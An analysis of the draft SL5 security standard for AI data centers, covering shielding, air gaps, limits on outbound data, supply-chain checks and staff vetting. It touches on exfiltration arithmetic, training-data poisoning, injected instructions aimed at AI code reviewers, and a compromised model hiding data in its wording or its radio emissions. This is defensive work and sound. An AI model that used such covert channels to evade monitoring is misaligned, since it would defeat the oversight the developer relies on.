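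Soundproofing protects almost nothing in a server hall. Technicians may say something sensitive over the noise of the fans, but they can have those conversations in another room. The sounds machines make depend on what they are doing, so a spy with a good microphone might learn something from them, but the rule does not cover deliberate interception.

Government rules set no acoustic requirement for a closed storage area with no space for discussions, and they can exempt a door that belongs to a declared non-discussion area. Thiergart and colleagues leave out these exceptions and ask for Sound Group 3 or 4 around every Red Zone, apparently because they adopted the rule with the rest of the SCIF standard. Vents and ducts must meet the sound rating along with the walls, and lining and baffling the ducts of a large air-cooled hall restricts airflow.

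Soundproofing would be more useful in researchers' offices than in the machine halls. The protected network can extend to offices in places such as San Francisco, where researchers would discuss training methods that a listener could remember and repeat. It would be sensible to soundproof those offices fully and declare the machine halls non-discussion areas.

### Radio leaks and shielded racks

TEMPEST measures guard against eavesdroppers, who can sometimes use a sensitive receiver to reconstruct what a machine is processing from the faint radio signals it gives off as its currents change. For a SCIF, a certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the building plans and decides which measures, if any, the site needs. A SCIF needs shielding if it processes information electronically and the signals would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the surrounding area that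 the operator can watch and control. Distance weakens radio signals, so a data center in the middle of a large fenced site is less likely to need shielding than an office with other tenants upstairs.

When the specialist does ask for shielding, the usual SCIF method is a layer of metal foil inside the wall. Thiergart and colleagues go much further, requiring radio shielding around the Red Zone and shielded rack enclosures for machines in a Weight Enclave that process protected models. The enclosures must meet the National Security Agency specification NSA 94-106 or an equivalent. That specification requires 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power.

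A company can't meet the NSA 94-106 shielding standard just by following the SCIF manual. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, describes construction projects that cite ICD 705 and NSA 94-106 as if they were interchangeable, and explains why they aren't. The foil named in the SCIF manual provides less than 100 decibels of shielding above 1.5 gigahertz, according to its manufacturer's data. Builders then screw drywall over the foil, and each screw makes a hole in it. The foil covers the walls but extends only a few inches onto the floor and ceiling. NSA 94-106 requires metal on all six sides, special doors, filters on every electrical line, and treated openings for air, pipes and optical fiber.

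Such shielding exists as a modular product for rooms, but putting it around individual racks is harder. Each rack in an AI cluster needs heavy power cables, coolant or a strong flow of air, and fast links to its neighbors, so a site with thousands of racks would need thousands of sets of filters and treated openings. A rack's shield would also stop working whenever a technician opened its door. One shield around a whole room has fewer openings to treat, though each is bigger, and it leaves the racks inside accessible. The drafters list both the attenuation that racks need and the level at which to isolate an enclave as undecided, so shielding the whole room remains an option. According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team is now prototyping mock data centers with frontier AI labs, which should help settle these questions.

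The value of shielding depends on what an eavesdropper wants to steal. If radio emissions leaked 1,000 bits a second, collecting half a terabyte of weights (4 trillion bits) would take about 127 years. Even at a million bits a second, it would take more than six weeks of clean reception. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, also counts the size of the weights as a defense against covert theft. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second at the lower rate, and a thief with the key and an encrypted copy of the weights could decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced model might vary its own machine's emissions to send messages out.

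The strictest shielding is therefore well justified for the equipment that handles keys, but less so for most of the racks. A developer with a limited budget would shield the key-handling equipment first.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) found that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings. The government has begun work on standards for AI data centers, but NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the controls for power and cooling to a separate initiative. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop on AI data center security included the SL5 draft and a talk on the government's own framework (NIST, 2026).

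### Technicians, phones and broken parts

Inside the United States, a SCIF's accrediting official can admit electronic devices, including some personal ones, after assessing their risk. Calculators and receive-only radios are low-risk. Tablets and simple cell phones are medium-risk and need modification, such as physically disabling the microphone. Smartphones, cameras and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth are high-risk, and the official may admit them only if they belong to the government or a contractor, are used for official business, and have safeguards that reduce the risk to low. Medical devices have a separate approval process.

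An AI developer could ban personal phones from its data halls tomorrow, though some staff would complain. Diagnostic equipment is harder to exclude. A visiting engineer's laptop has storage, radios and a microphone, but the engineer may be unable to do the job without it. The company could buy its own diagnostic laptops, remove their radios and keep the laptops on site permanently. Thiergart and colleagues would make this nearly compulsory, since they permit no wireless devices in a Red Zone.

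ICD 705 requires people who install or maintain telecommunications systems in a SCIF to hold the right clearance or be escorted at all times by someone with SCI access and technical knowledge. The technical knowledge matters because an escort without it couldn't tell a replacement network card from a spying device. In a Red Zone, any visitor below SenL-5 needs a SenL-5 escort, the operator logs everything the visitor does, and two authorized people must be present.

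Rough arithmetic suggests that this is affordable. A site with 5,000 racks, each needing one hands-on repair a year, would have about 14 repairs a day. If each repair takes two hours and occupies two SenL-5 staff, the site needs about 55 staff-hours a day, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. A failure rate ten times higher would require 70 people, a significant expense but a small one compared with the hardware. Finding these people may be difficult, because they must pass the company's most intrusive vetting, understand the equipment, and be willing to spend their days watching others make repairs.

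Training repair staff to SenL-5 and keeping them on site would reduce the number of visitors. Manufacturers usually send their own engineers, so developers would have to negotiate this change when they buy the machines.

### Building fast and building securely

ICD 705 applies before construction starts. The site security manager writes a construction security plan, and the accrediting official must approve it before the contract is awarded and approve the design before building begins. The builder should be a US company using US citizens. It may also use permanent residents, but the official must then ensure extra safeguards, as for any workers who are not citizens. Depending on the plan, guards check identities, search people at random and inspect vehicles, and the security manager inspects the site periodically until the work ends. These measures are meant to stop anyone from hiding a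 microphone or transmitter in a wall, where it would be hard to find later.

AI companies build in nearly the opposite way. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group whose members sell security equipment, describes campuses that open in overlapping phases, with racks already running next to heavy construction. The group also says that physical protection often gets 5 percent or less of the building budget, sometimes under 1 percent at the largest companies, and that designers tend to cut it late to save money. Its members would benefit from larger security budgets, but its description of overlapping phases does not depend on that interest.

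The rules do not forbid building in phases. When a SCIF is renovated, they call for barriers that keep construction workers away from the operating area and block their view of it, and an AI campus could treat each new hall the same way. But having to get the design approved early constrains a company that changes its plans with each new generation of chips.

An owner can also convert a finished hall by adding locks, alarms, grilles and even a shielded room, but can't go back and watch the original workers. The government takes this problem seriously enough that some SCIFs abroad must strip a space by "maximum demolition" before expanding into it if it wasn't protected at the Secret level. Domestic rules don't go that far, but a developer worried about the most capable states has the same problem. This is the best reason for the SL5 drafters' decision to begin with buildings, since a company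 that wants to switch to SL5 within months must have supervised the construction years earlier.

ICD 705 allows a SCIF in a building that someone else owns, and lets the building's own access controls count as security in depth if a formal agreement covers them. The boundary is harder to draw in a shared data center. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) points to the "meet-me room", where different companies' networks connect, which forms part of each tenant's perimeter although the tenants don't control it. An air-gapped hall wouldn't need that room for internet access, but the landlord's staff might still run the pumps and the power. A developer could reasonably lease an entire building on these terms, but a cage in a shared hall would be very hard to bring up to standard.

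Leasing abroad conflicts more directly with the Top Secret rule. Under the eCFR text, holders may store classified information overseas only at facilities the US government controls, unless a treaty or other international agreement provides otherwise. A private company could build a foreign facility with the walls and alarms of a SCIF, but it has no equivalent of an embassy, so the host government would still have the power to send in its police.

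### Where the equipment comes from

Everything so far concerns the room, but an attacker who has altered a machine before delivery doesn't need to break in. The SCIF rules offer comparatively little protection against this. The chapter on SCIFs abroad has a section on how builders must buy, ship and store construction materials. The chapter on domestic SCIFs has no such section, and neither chapter covers where server chips come from.

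*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the Gladstone AI report that Arnold drew on, treats the hardware supply chain as one of several weaknesses in data centers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays its conclusion that existing weaknesses could doom a government superintelligence project from the start. Much of the worry is about components, which "are mostly or exclusively built in China", according to TIME as quoted in Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China*. The main processors come from elsewhere, as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. Manufacturing in a friendly country is safer than in a hostile one, but a spy could still work at the factory.

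Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can change a chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses every other protection. Their remedies come largely from NIST's guidance on supply chains. The developer would keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously, pass its requirements down to their subcontractors, and buy from lists of qualified manufacturers. Before using critical hardware, and periodically afterwards, it would examine the parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It would also test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work (the later discussion of serving customers covers those features).

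Sampling works well for finding a bad batch but poorly for finding a few bad chips. If an attacker has altered ten chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the developer tests 1,000 at random, the sample has just under a 10 percent chance of including even one of them. Even then, the test may not reveal the change. For example, a chip with a hidden circuit elsewhere may pass a test of whether memory isolation works as specified. Repeating the inspections later means taking racks out of service to X-ray them. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* argues that AI data centers have to run around the clock, because the hardware costs far more than the electricity and is in short supply.

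The government can get some of its chips from vetted manufacturers through its Trusted Foundry program. Private companies can use the program only when they are contracting for the government, and even then Thiergart and colleagues expect it to suit only some components. They also suggest buying from several suppliers so that one compromise does not affect everything. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that few companies sell the key AI hardware, which makes this difficult and leaves buyers with little power to demand changes.

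So a developer would have to put some machines it can't fully trust inside a building it does trust. This is reasonable protection against theft, because a back door in a chip is of little use to a spy if the chip has no connection to the outside and its radio signals don't get past the shield. That benefit justifies some of the cost of the enclosure. But the building hardly helps against sabotage, because a chip can quietly corrupt a training run or fail on a chosen date without sending anything out.

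## Can AI be trained on a network cut off from the outside?

AI can be trained on a network cut off from the outside, as long as the whole training run fits at one site. Once the chips, code and training text are inside, training does not need the internet. Isolation slows researchers down, and it nearly rules out training across several sites, because a link fast enough to keep the sites in sync is also fast enough for someone to steal the model over it.

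### How the government isolates its networks

The US government keeps classified information on its own networks. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries TS/SCI. Both connect many distant offices, so isolation here means separation from the internet and from each other. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Defense Department briefing, calls each such network a "security domain", with one security level, one policy and one authority in charge.

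eCFR's *Safeguarding*, the part of the federal regulations on protecting classified information, leaves the details to two other sets of rules. One comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, and the other is Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503).

Under CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an agency rates each system low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ordinary federal systems apply the highest of the three ratings to all three, but national security systems keep them separate. This would suit a training cluster, because its weights need the strongest protection against theft and tampering, while a day's outage would cost money without exposing them. A developer could therefore rate availability lower and spend less on backup equipment.

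The ratings determine a starting list of controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalog that the SL5 Standard also builds on. Systems that hold classified information or connect to other domains need additional lists. CNSS assumes that insider threats exist and that advanced attackers may already be in the network. An agency may drop a control that addresses no risk to its system, but a lack of money or staff is not a valid reason to drop one. A company following these rules voluntarily would have to apply the same restriction to itself.

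ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, the October 2024 version of ICD 503, covers the decision to let a system operate. A security assessor examines the system, then a separate authorizing official, who must be a government employee, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and may attach conditions. The directive also requires continuous monitoring and "Zero Trust", which means continually checking users and devices, even those already inside the network.

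These precautions matter because air gaps fail. Unintended connections have been found on Secret and Top Secret networks, and Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks as an attack method.

### Encryption and protected cables

Classified data sent between buildings must travel either over a system authorized by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) or through a protected distribution system, according to STIG Viewer's *Classified Transmission* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist.

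A protected distribution system is hardened or guarded cabling for unencrypted data. CNSS's *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015) emphasizes detecting tampering more than preventing it. Between buildings, the cable usually runs through sealed conduit buried a meter deep, on land the operator owns or leases. Where the threat is medium, the conduit also needs a casing of concrete or something equally hard to break into. If the cable carries Top Secret or SCI data, someone must inspect the route at random times, twice a day in a low-threat area and four times a day in a medium-threat one, unless alarms or constant observation replace the inspections.

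Protected cabling is not allowed to cross an uncontrolled area, so an AI campus could use it to link its own halls but not to connect to another city.

Over longer distances, the government relies on encryption. The NSA certifies the traditional equipment, called Type 1, for classified use. A newer program, Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), uses commercial products. NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that data passes through two nested, independent encryption tunnels, so a flaw in one does not expose the data. Classified information can then cross an untrusted network. The NSA considers CSfC first, and sees a "strong business case" for using it to replace protected cabling.

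### Gateways between networks

When information has to move between security domains, it must pass through a controlled gateway called a cross-domain solution. Unlike a firewall, which normally connects networks at the same security level, this gateway connects networks at different levels. It lets only a few kinds of data through and inspects their contents.

Adam describes three types. A transfer gateway moves data after filtering it for malicious content and accidental leaks. An access gateway lets someone on a secret network operate a computer on a less secure one. Keystrokes and mouse movements go to that computer, and only an image of its screen comes back. A multilevel system stores data labeled with different security levels and controls who can access it. Some transfers use simpler methods. Bachicha, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, mentions data diodes, which let data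 flow in only one direction, and "sneakernet", which means carrying the data by hand.

The NSA oversees security testing of new gateways. Adam recommends buying an existing product, because a new one takes at least two to five years and millions of dollars to build. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it would have to start developing a new gateway as early as it starts work on its buildings.

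Content filters are also less reliable for AI output than for military messages. A filter can check that a military message has the right format and contains no forbidden markings. But a compromised model could hide data in its choice of words, and its answer would still pass the filter.

### The SL5 Network and its Weight Enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose developing, training and internally using protected models on an "SL5 Network" with no external connections. The network may span several data centers and offices, joined by encrypted links. It contains Weight Enclaves, each confined to a single facility. An enclave holds only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training the model, running it, fine-tuning it and studying its internal workings. Researchers elsewhere on the network send requests to the model and receive answers through a controlled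 interface.

Enclave computers run only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, which the AI chips check before running the code. The draft prohibits interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, sees the result and types another, because each command would be untested code.

Signatures do not fully solve the problem, because an attacker might combine approved operations in a harmful way, such as using one to read a block of weights and another to write a block of data to an output file. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defenses. The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, or the company could merge operations into larger units and verify that these cannot leak data, even in combination. They leave open whether either approach is practical for training and other ordinary AI work.

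In some respects the design is stricter than the government's rules. SCIF rules require protected cabling only for unencrypted traffic, while the SL5 draft requires it for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone. The draft also requires links between facilities to use two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The NSA once had a similar rule but now allows one manufacturer to supply both layers if it can show that they are independent enough, according to *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, a page by Curtiss-Wright, which sells such equipment.

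The cabling requirement is hard to apply over long distances. CNSS forbids protected cabling across uncontrolled land, so under a literal reading, a researcher in San Francisco could not receive an answer from an enclave in Texas. Elsewhere in the draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe the cabling as a measure for nearby connections. They probably intend it for a single campus, with encryptors alone protecting the rest of the route.

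The encryptors may be weaker than the government's. The draft requires them to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a four-level federal standard for cryptographic equipment. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that Type 1 equipment, which only the government and its contractors can get, meets a higher standard. They would prefer Type 1 if the government cooperated, and they are unsure whether Level 3 is enough against a leading state.

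This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the NSA's commercial program also relies on two layers of commercial encryption. But the NSA approves the products, publishes designs for combining them and requires users to register each installation. A private company could follow much the same design, but without the NSA's oversight.

### Screening what comes in

An air gap does not stop an attack hidden in the training data. An attacker could plant text on the web that teaches a model a secret behavior, or put instructions in a software package to mislead an AI system that reviews code. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat such material as a kind of malicious code.

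All outside data, including training text, test questions, software, images, audio and video, would first go to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors would scan the data and quarantine anything they flag, and human reviewers would examine all or a sample of what was quarantined. The company would record which detector version screened which data, so that it could rescan the data when detectors improve.

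The amount of human work depends on how often the detectors flag a document. Suppose a training set has 10 billion documents and the detectors flag one in 10,000. Reviewers would then have a million documents to read, which would take about eight people a year at a minute per document. If the detectors flag one in 100, the same job would take more than 800 people, and the company would have to review only a sample.

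Attacks that the detectors miss are a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues say that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft requires companies to invest in better methods, but nobody knows whether these will be ready in time. As with altered chips, sabotage is harder to stop than theft, because stealing the weights would still require getting them out of the enclave, even if the model had a planted behavior.

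### The limit on outbound data

The draft's main defense against that is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit is meant to work even if an intruder controls the computers inside and nobody notices. If S is the size of the file in bytes and B is the speed of the link in bits per second, the time in seconds to copy the file out is

T = 8S / B

The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to transfer the model out of the network at three speeds. It also gives times for a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight and for one at a tenth of the original size, the largest effective size that RAND advises defenders to assume.

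| Copy | Size | 100 gigabits per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 2 terabytes | 160 seconds | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 4 bits per weight | 0.5 terabytes | 40 seconds | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| A tenth of the original | 0.2 terabytes | 16 seconds | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |

A limit of 1 megabit per second still allows a lot of ordinary use. A token of text takes about 4 bytes, so the link can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. At an average of 500 tokens per answer, that is more than five million answers a day, probably enough for a company's own staff. Serving the public is a separate problem, covered later. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only summaries of results.

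This defense works because the weights are much larger than the model's answers. Unlike a content filter, the equipment does not have to interpret the data passing through it. The defense would be useless for most government secrets, because a ten-page intelligence report would get through in a few seconds at most. It also does little to protect a developer's research, since 100 megabytes of training code could leave in about 13 minutes.

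The drafters have not yet chosen a number for the limit. A company can calculate one by deciding how long a theft should take and solving the formula for B, which gives B = 8S / T. For the theft of a 4-bit copy of a trillion-weight model to take a year, the limit must be about 127 kilobits per second, enough for roughly 4,000 tokens a second. On RAND's more cautious assumption, the limit falls to about 51 kilobits per second, or 1,600 tokens a second.

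One sensible target is for stealing the model to take as long as freely downloadable models take to catch up. Government estimates put that at about six to eight months, although a developer's unreleased model may be further ahead. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would finish copying the full 16-bit file at about the time similar models became public. A 4-bit copy would take 46 days, so the thief could use it for months before then. For a model of this size, 1 megabit per second is therefore too high a limit unless the company is confident it would notice a theft within a few weeks.

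Monitoring makes the limit more effective. A thief who fills the whole link will probably disrupt normal work and attract attention. Hiding the stolen data in 1 percent of the traffic takes 100 times as long, or more than 12 years for the 4-bit copy at 1 megabit. The limit is less effective when several enclaves hold the same model. If there are ten, each with its own 1-megabit link, an intruder in all of them can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in under five days. To prevent this, the company would have to divide one limit among the enclaves.

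### Training at several sites

A developer may want to train one model at several sites because no single site has enough power or chips. Each site calculates changes to the weights from its share of the data, and the sites then combine their changes. Without compression, each site's set of changes is about as large as the model.

For a trillion-weight model, sending one 2-terabyte update a day requires about 185 megabits per second, which is 185 times a limit of 1 megabit per second. An intruder who took over that link could send out the whole model in a day. Conventional training combines the changes after every step, so with a step every ten seconds, the link would have to carry 1.6 terabits per second.

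If engineers could compress a daily update to a hundredth of its size, it would need only about 1.9 megabits per second. At that speed, stealing the 16-bit weights would take 100 days, and stealing the 4-bit copy would take 25 days. A company might accept that risk, but it would have to show that training still worked well with such small and infrequent updates.

Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between enclaves at different facilities and require any transfer too large for the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. In their speculative example, several sites do reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks) and exchange updates on drives once a day.

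Drives have plenty of capacity. A 2-terabyte drive that takes six hours to arrive moves an average of about 740 megabits per second. But the delay rules out any method that combines updates every few seconds or minutes.

Under the government's courier rules in the eCFR, Top Secret material may travel with an authorized courier but never by mail or commercial carrier. The courier must keep it under constant protection and deliver it directly, in two layers of packaging that would show tampering. The NSA's commercial program also has a design for encrypting stored data in two independent layers. A developer could adopt both practices and send the decryption keys separately. The SL5 draft would also require two people, at least one with SenL-5 clearance, to approve any operation on the weights. These steps are manageable for a daily trip between two sites but become a serious burden with ten.

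The draft is stricter about links between sites than the government is with its own secrets. CNSS prefers approved encryption for connecting several sites, and the NSA's two-tunnel design lets classified data cross untrusted networks. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state, even with several encryptors in series, and list this among their three main open questions.

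The argument for allowing fast encrypted links between sites is that a ban could stop a developer from combining the sites' power supplies, and that anyone who taps the cable gets only encrypted data. The argument against is that the outbound limit is meant to protect the model even when other defenses have failed. An attacker who has compromised both encryptors can steal the model over a fast link in minutes or hours. A developer that can fit its largest training run on one campus doesn't need links between sites. If the campus counts as a single facility, protected cables can connect its halls at full speed, because the limit applies only at the enclave's boundary.

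### The cost to researchers

AI researchers typically download outside software, use cloud tools and run many small experiments, changing the code each time. An air gap interferes with all of this. It also weakens security by delaying fixes for software flaws. F5, a company that sells products for isolated networks, says in *AI security for air-gapped networks* that most AI security tools rely on a connection for license checks, updates and information about new threats. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI labs want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development, so whether companies adopt an air gap may well depend on how much it slows them down.

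The SL5 draft's main remedy is to keep most research out of the enclaves. On the rest of the SL5 Network, researchers can run lower-risk models. They can also run code that has not had full human review, in confined environments with limited privileges. A researcher could try an idea on a small model, revise it several times, and ask for a signature only when the idea is ready for the large one.

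The company can also bring in many outside tools. It could keep an internal library of screened software packages and update it regularly. It could replace cloud-based coding assistants with its own model, which would run in an enclave and answer requests from the SL5 Network. This fits the main use case Thiergart and colleagues consider, a company close to automating AI research, where models write the experiments and the confined environments run them.

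Looking something up on the web would be more awkward. The government's access gateways let people view a less secure network from a secret one, but the draft's ban on external connections appears to rule out these gateways. Researchers would need a second computer in a Black Zone and could not copy code directly from one machine to the other.

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal calculations, would lose the most. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 16-bit numbers per token. The data for one token is then 3.2 megabytes, which takes about 26 seconds to leave the enclave at 1 megabit per second. A text of 1,300 tokens, or roughly a thousand words, would take more than nine hours. They would therefore have to do the analysis inside the enclave, where every change to the code needs testing and a signature.

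A company could reduce the delay by signing a general analysis program once and letting researchers change its settings. Reviewers would have to make sure that no combination of settings let the program copy weights. Automated tests could approve routine changes within minutes and send only unusual ones to a person. But anyone who controlled those tests could decide what code runs next to the weights, so the testing system would need protection as strict as the enclave's.

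## Can an AI company vet its staff as the government vets people for Top Secret access?

An AI company can copy much of the government's process, including the long questionnaire, the interviews and the monitoring. It can't search intelligence files or most law-enforcement databases, and it can't normally make its staff take a polygraph. Private vetting should catch many false identities, bad debts and undisclosed second jobs, but it would probably miss someone carefully prepared by a foreign intelligence service. That gap matters because even an isolated network depends on the people who sign its code and carry its drives.

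### One engineer's path to Top Secret and SCI

Suppose a defense contractor wants to hire an engineer to run computers that hold Top Secret intelligence. The agency behind the contract has already judged how much damage someone in that job could do. According to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, this "position designation" determines how deeply the government looks into the person's life. The contractor makes her a conditional offer and sponsors her for a clearance.

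She then fills in a questionnaire, long known as the SF-86, which runs to more than 100 pages on paper. It covers her homes and jobs over the past ten years, along with foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health history. Lying on it is a federal crime. She also gives her fingerprints. The agency checks her identity, citizenship and credit, searches federal law-enforcement databases, and may grant an interim clearance so that she can start work.

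The investigation comes next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations, according to Walsh and colleagues. An investigator checks the applicant's answers against records, interviews her, and talks to her references and others who know her.

An adjudicator reads the file and decides whether she is eligible under the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). Three guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. The others cover finances, alcohol, drugs, crime, sexual behavior, psychological conditions, personal conduct, outside activities, and how the person has handled protected information and computer systems. Each guideline lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that can offset them. For example, hiding a small debt could lead to a denial,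 even if a larger, older debt that she is paying off might not count against her. The adjudicator considers her life as a whole and must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. If she is denied, she may be able to appeal.

For SCI, an intelligence agency also has to approve the applicant under Intelligence Community Directive 704 (ICD 704). The agency considers whether a foreign power could pressure her family or others close to her. Some agencies also require a polygraph, a medical exam or a psychological exam. The CIA gives its applicants a polygraph, a former CIA official writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Each agency judges risk against its own mission, so one may turn down an applicant another would accept.

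A candidate for SCI access signs nondisclosure agreements that bind her for life before anyone briefs her on a compartment. The SCI agreement also requires her to submit certain writings for government review before she publishes them.

The government keeps checking her after that. It used to reinvestigate cleared people every five to ten years, but continuous vetting has largely replaced this. An automated system searches for new information in seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records, and anything specific to her agency. She updates her questionnaire every five years. She must also report foreign trips and close or continuing foreign contacts.

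### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs reports that initial Top Secret cases for contractors' employees took an average of 243 days, or about eight months, in the latest 2026 figures. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126.

Official statistics often look better because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. For example, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives an average of 60 days, down from 157, for the fastest 90% of investigations in the category that includes Top Secret. The 97-day average is for contractors only, but if both averages covered the same cases, the slowest tenth would take about 430 days each. A few very slow cases clearly make a large difference. They could easily include the people an AI company most wants to hire, since years abroad and foreign relatives take longer to investigate.

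Older figures may also be unreliable. According to the recruiting blog post *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, Congress's auditors found in December 2025 that 86 percent of the timeliness statistics they analyzed were inaccurate, and that the errors made the process look faster than it was.

The agency is trying to speed up background checks with AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who describes having AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bringing them to a human. That could shorten the investigation considerably, but adjudication now takes longer than investigation, and a person still has to make the final judgment. Pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, partly because continuous vetting kept producing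 alerts that someone had to resolve.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers going through federal vetting of all kinds can start on a preliminary determination, before the final decision. The weakness of early access is that people see secrets before investigators finish vetting them. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim TS/SCI access for up to six months so that new officials could begin work. One White House aide reportedly worked for more than a year without completing the process.

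A wait of 243 days is about as long as the best freely downloadable models take to catch up with the frontier. A new engineer who waited that long before getting access to the weights could miss an entire model generation. The fee is a smaller obstacle than the delay. At the $5,890 that DCSA charges agencies outside the Defense Department, investigating 50 people would cost just under $300,000.

### The Sensitivity Levels

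The March 2026 draft of the SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) has the company assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The company reviews these assignments at least once a year. Every employee fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's, which the company checks against sources it can lawfully access.

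| Level | Background checks | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86; the company rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months | An ordinary confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limiting second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also giving notice of travel and getting a second person's approval for critical operations |
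| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with rescreening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

The company also monitors staff more closely at higher levels, from periodic criminal record checks and account audits at the lowest to close observation of everything a custodian does on the compartmented systems at the highest. It screens people again immediately if they move to a higher-level role or if monitoring turns up a warning sign.

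Under the rescreening schedule, the company rescreens a custodian of the weights only five months sooner than an office worker with no special access. Both intervals are much shorter than the government's old five to ten years, but a short interval helps only if the search can find something. A company that searches public records every 13 months may still learn less than a government that continuously checks border crossings and reports of suspicious payments. The company's real advantage is that it can see every command a custodian types on its computers.

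The March draft has a more serious problem with the top level. Taken literally, its escort rule for Red Zones also covers researchers' offices on the SL5 Network, so a SenL-4 researcher would need a SenL-5 escort to work at their own desk. The company would have to hire many escorts or put nearly all its researchers through vetting designed for a few dozen custodians.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) may have noticed this. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* dates an update to June 4, 2026. In the updated text, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* control refers to vetting people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, a much smaller group. It also describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research and no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews, so a company that wants to start now has less to copy than it had in March.

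Government clearances are also easier to transfer between organizations than the Sensitivity Levels. Within the Department of War, approving the transfer of an already vetted worker takes about two days. AI researchers change employers often, and each new employer will have to repeat the vetting unless the companies agree to accept each other's decisions.

### What a company can't look up

A company can buy fairly good information on credit and public records, two of the seven categories in continuous vetting. It can get some information on a third, crime, from court records and commercial databases. But private employers generally can't access the FBI's national fingerprint-based criminal records unless a law allows it for their industry.

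The remaining categories are the most useful against spies. Banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and are not allowed to disclose those reports to an employer. The government keeps records of who crosses the border. Most importantly, a government investigator can check whether an applicant's name, phone number or business partner appears in counterintelligence files. Suppose an engineer has lunch every month with a man who says he is a venture capitalist, but the FBI knows he works for a foreign intelligence service. Even if the engineer honestly reported every lunch on the company's form, the company would see nothing wrong.

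The company also has less power to make people tell the truth. Lying to a federal investigator can lead to prison, whereas the usual penalty for lying on a private form is dismissal, which won't deter someone who plans to leave with the weights.

An AI company can almost never polygraph its staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even requesting a test. It has exceptions for investigating a specific theft, for a few industries, and for government testing of some contractors' employees on national security work, but none lets an AI company screen its staff routinely. This may be a small loss because the accuracy of polygraph screening is disputed, though the interview around the test does lead some applicants to admit things they had left off the form.

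### What employment law allows

State and federal employment laws restrict the background searches a company can make. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies to background reports an employer buys from an outside investigator. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent, and let the applicant request a copy of the report.

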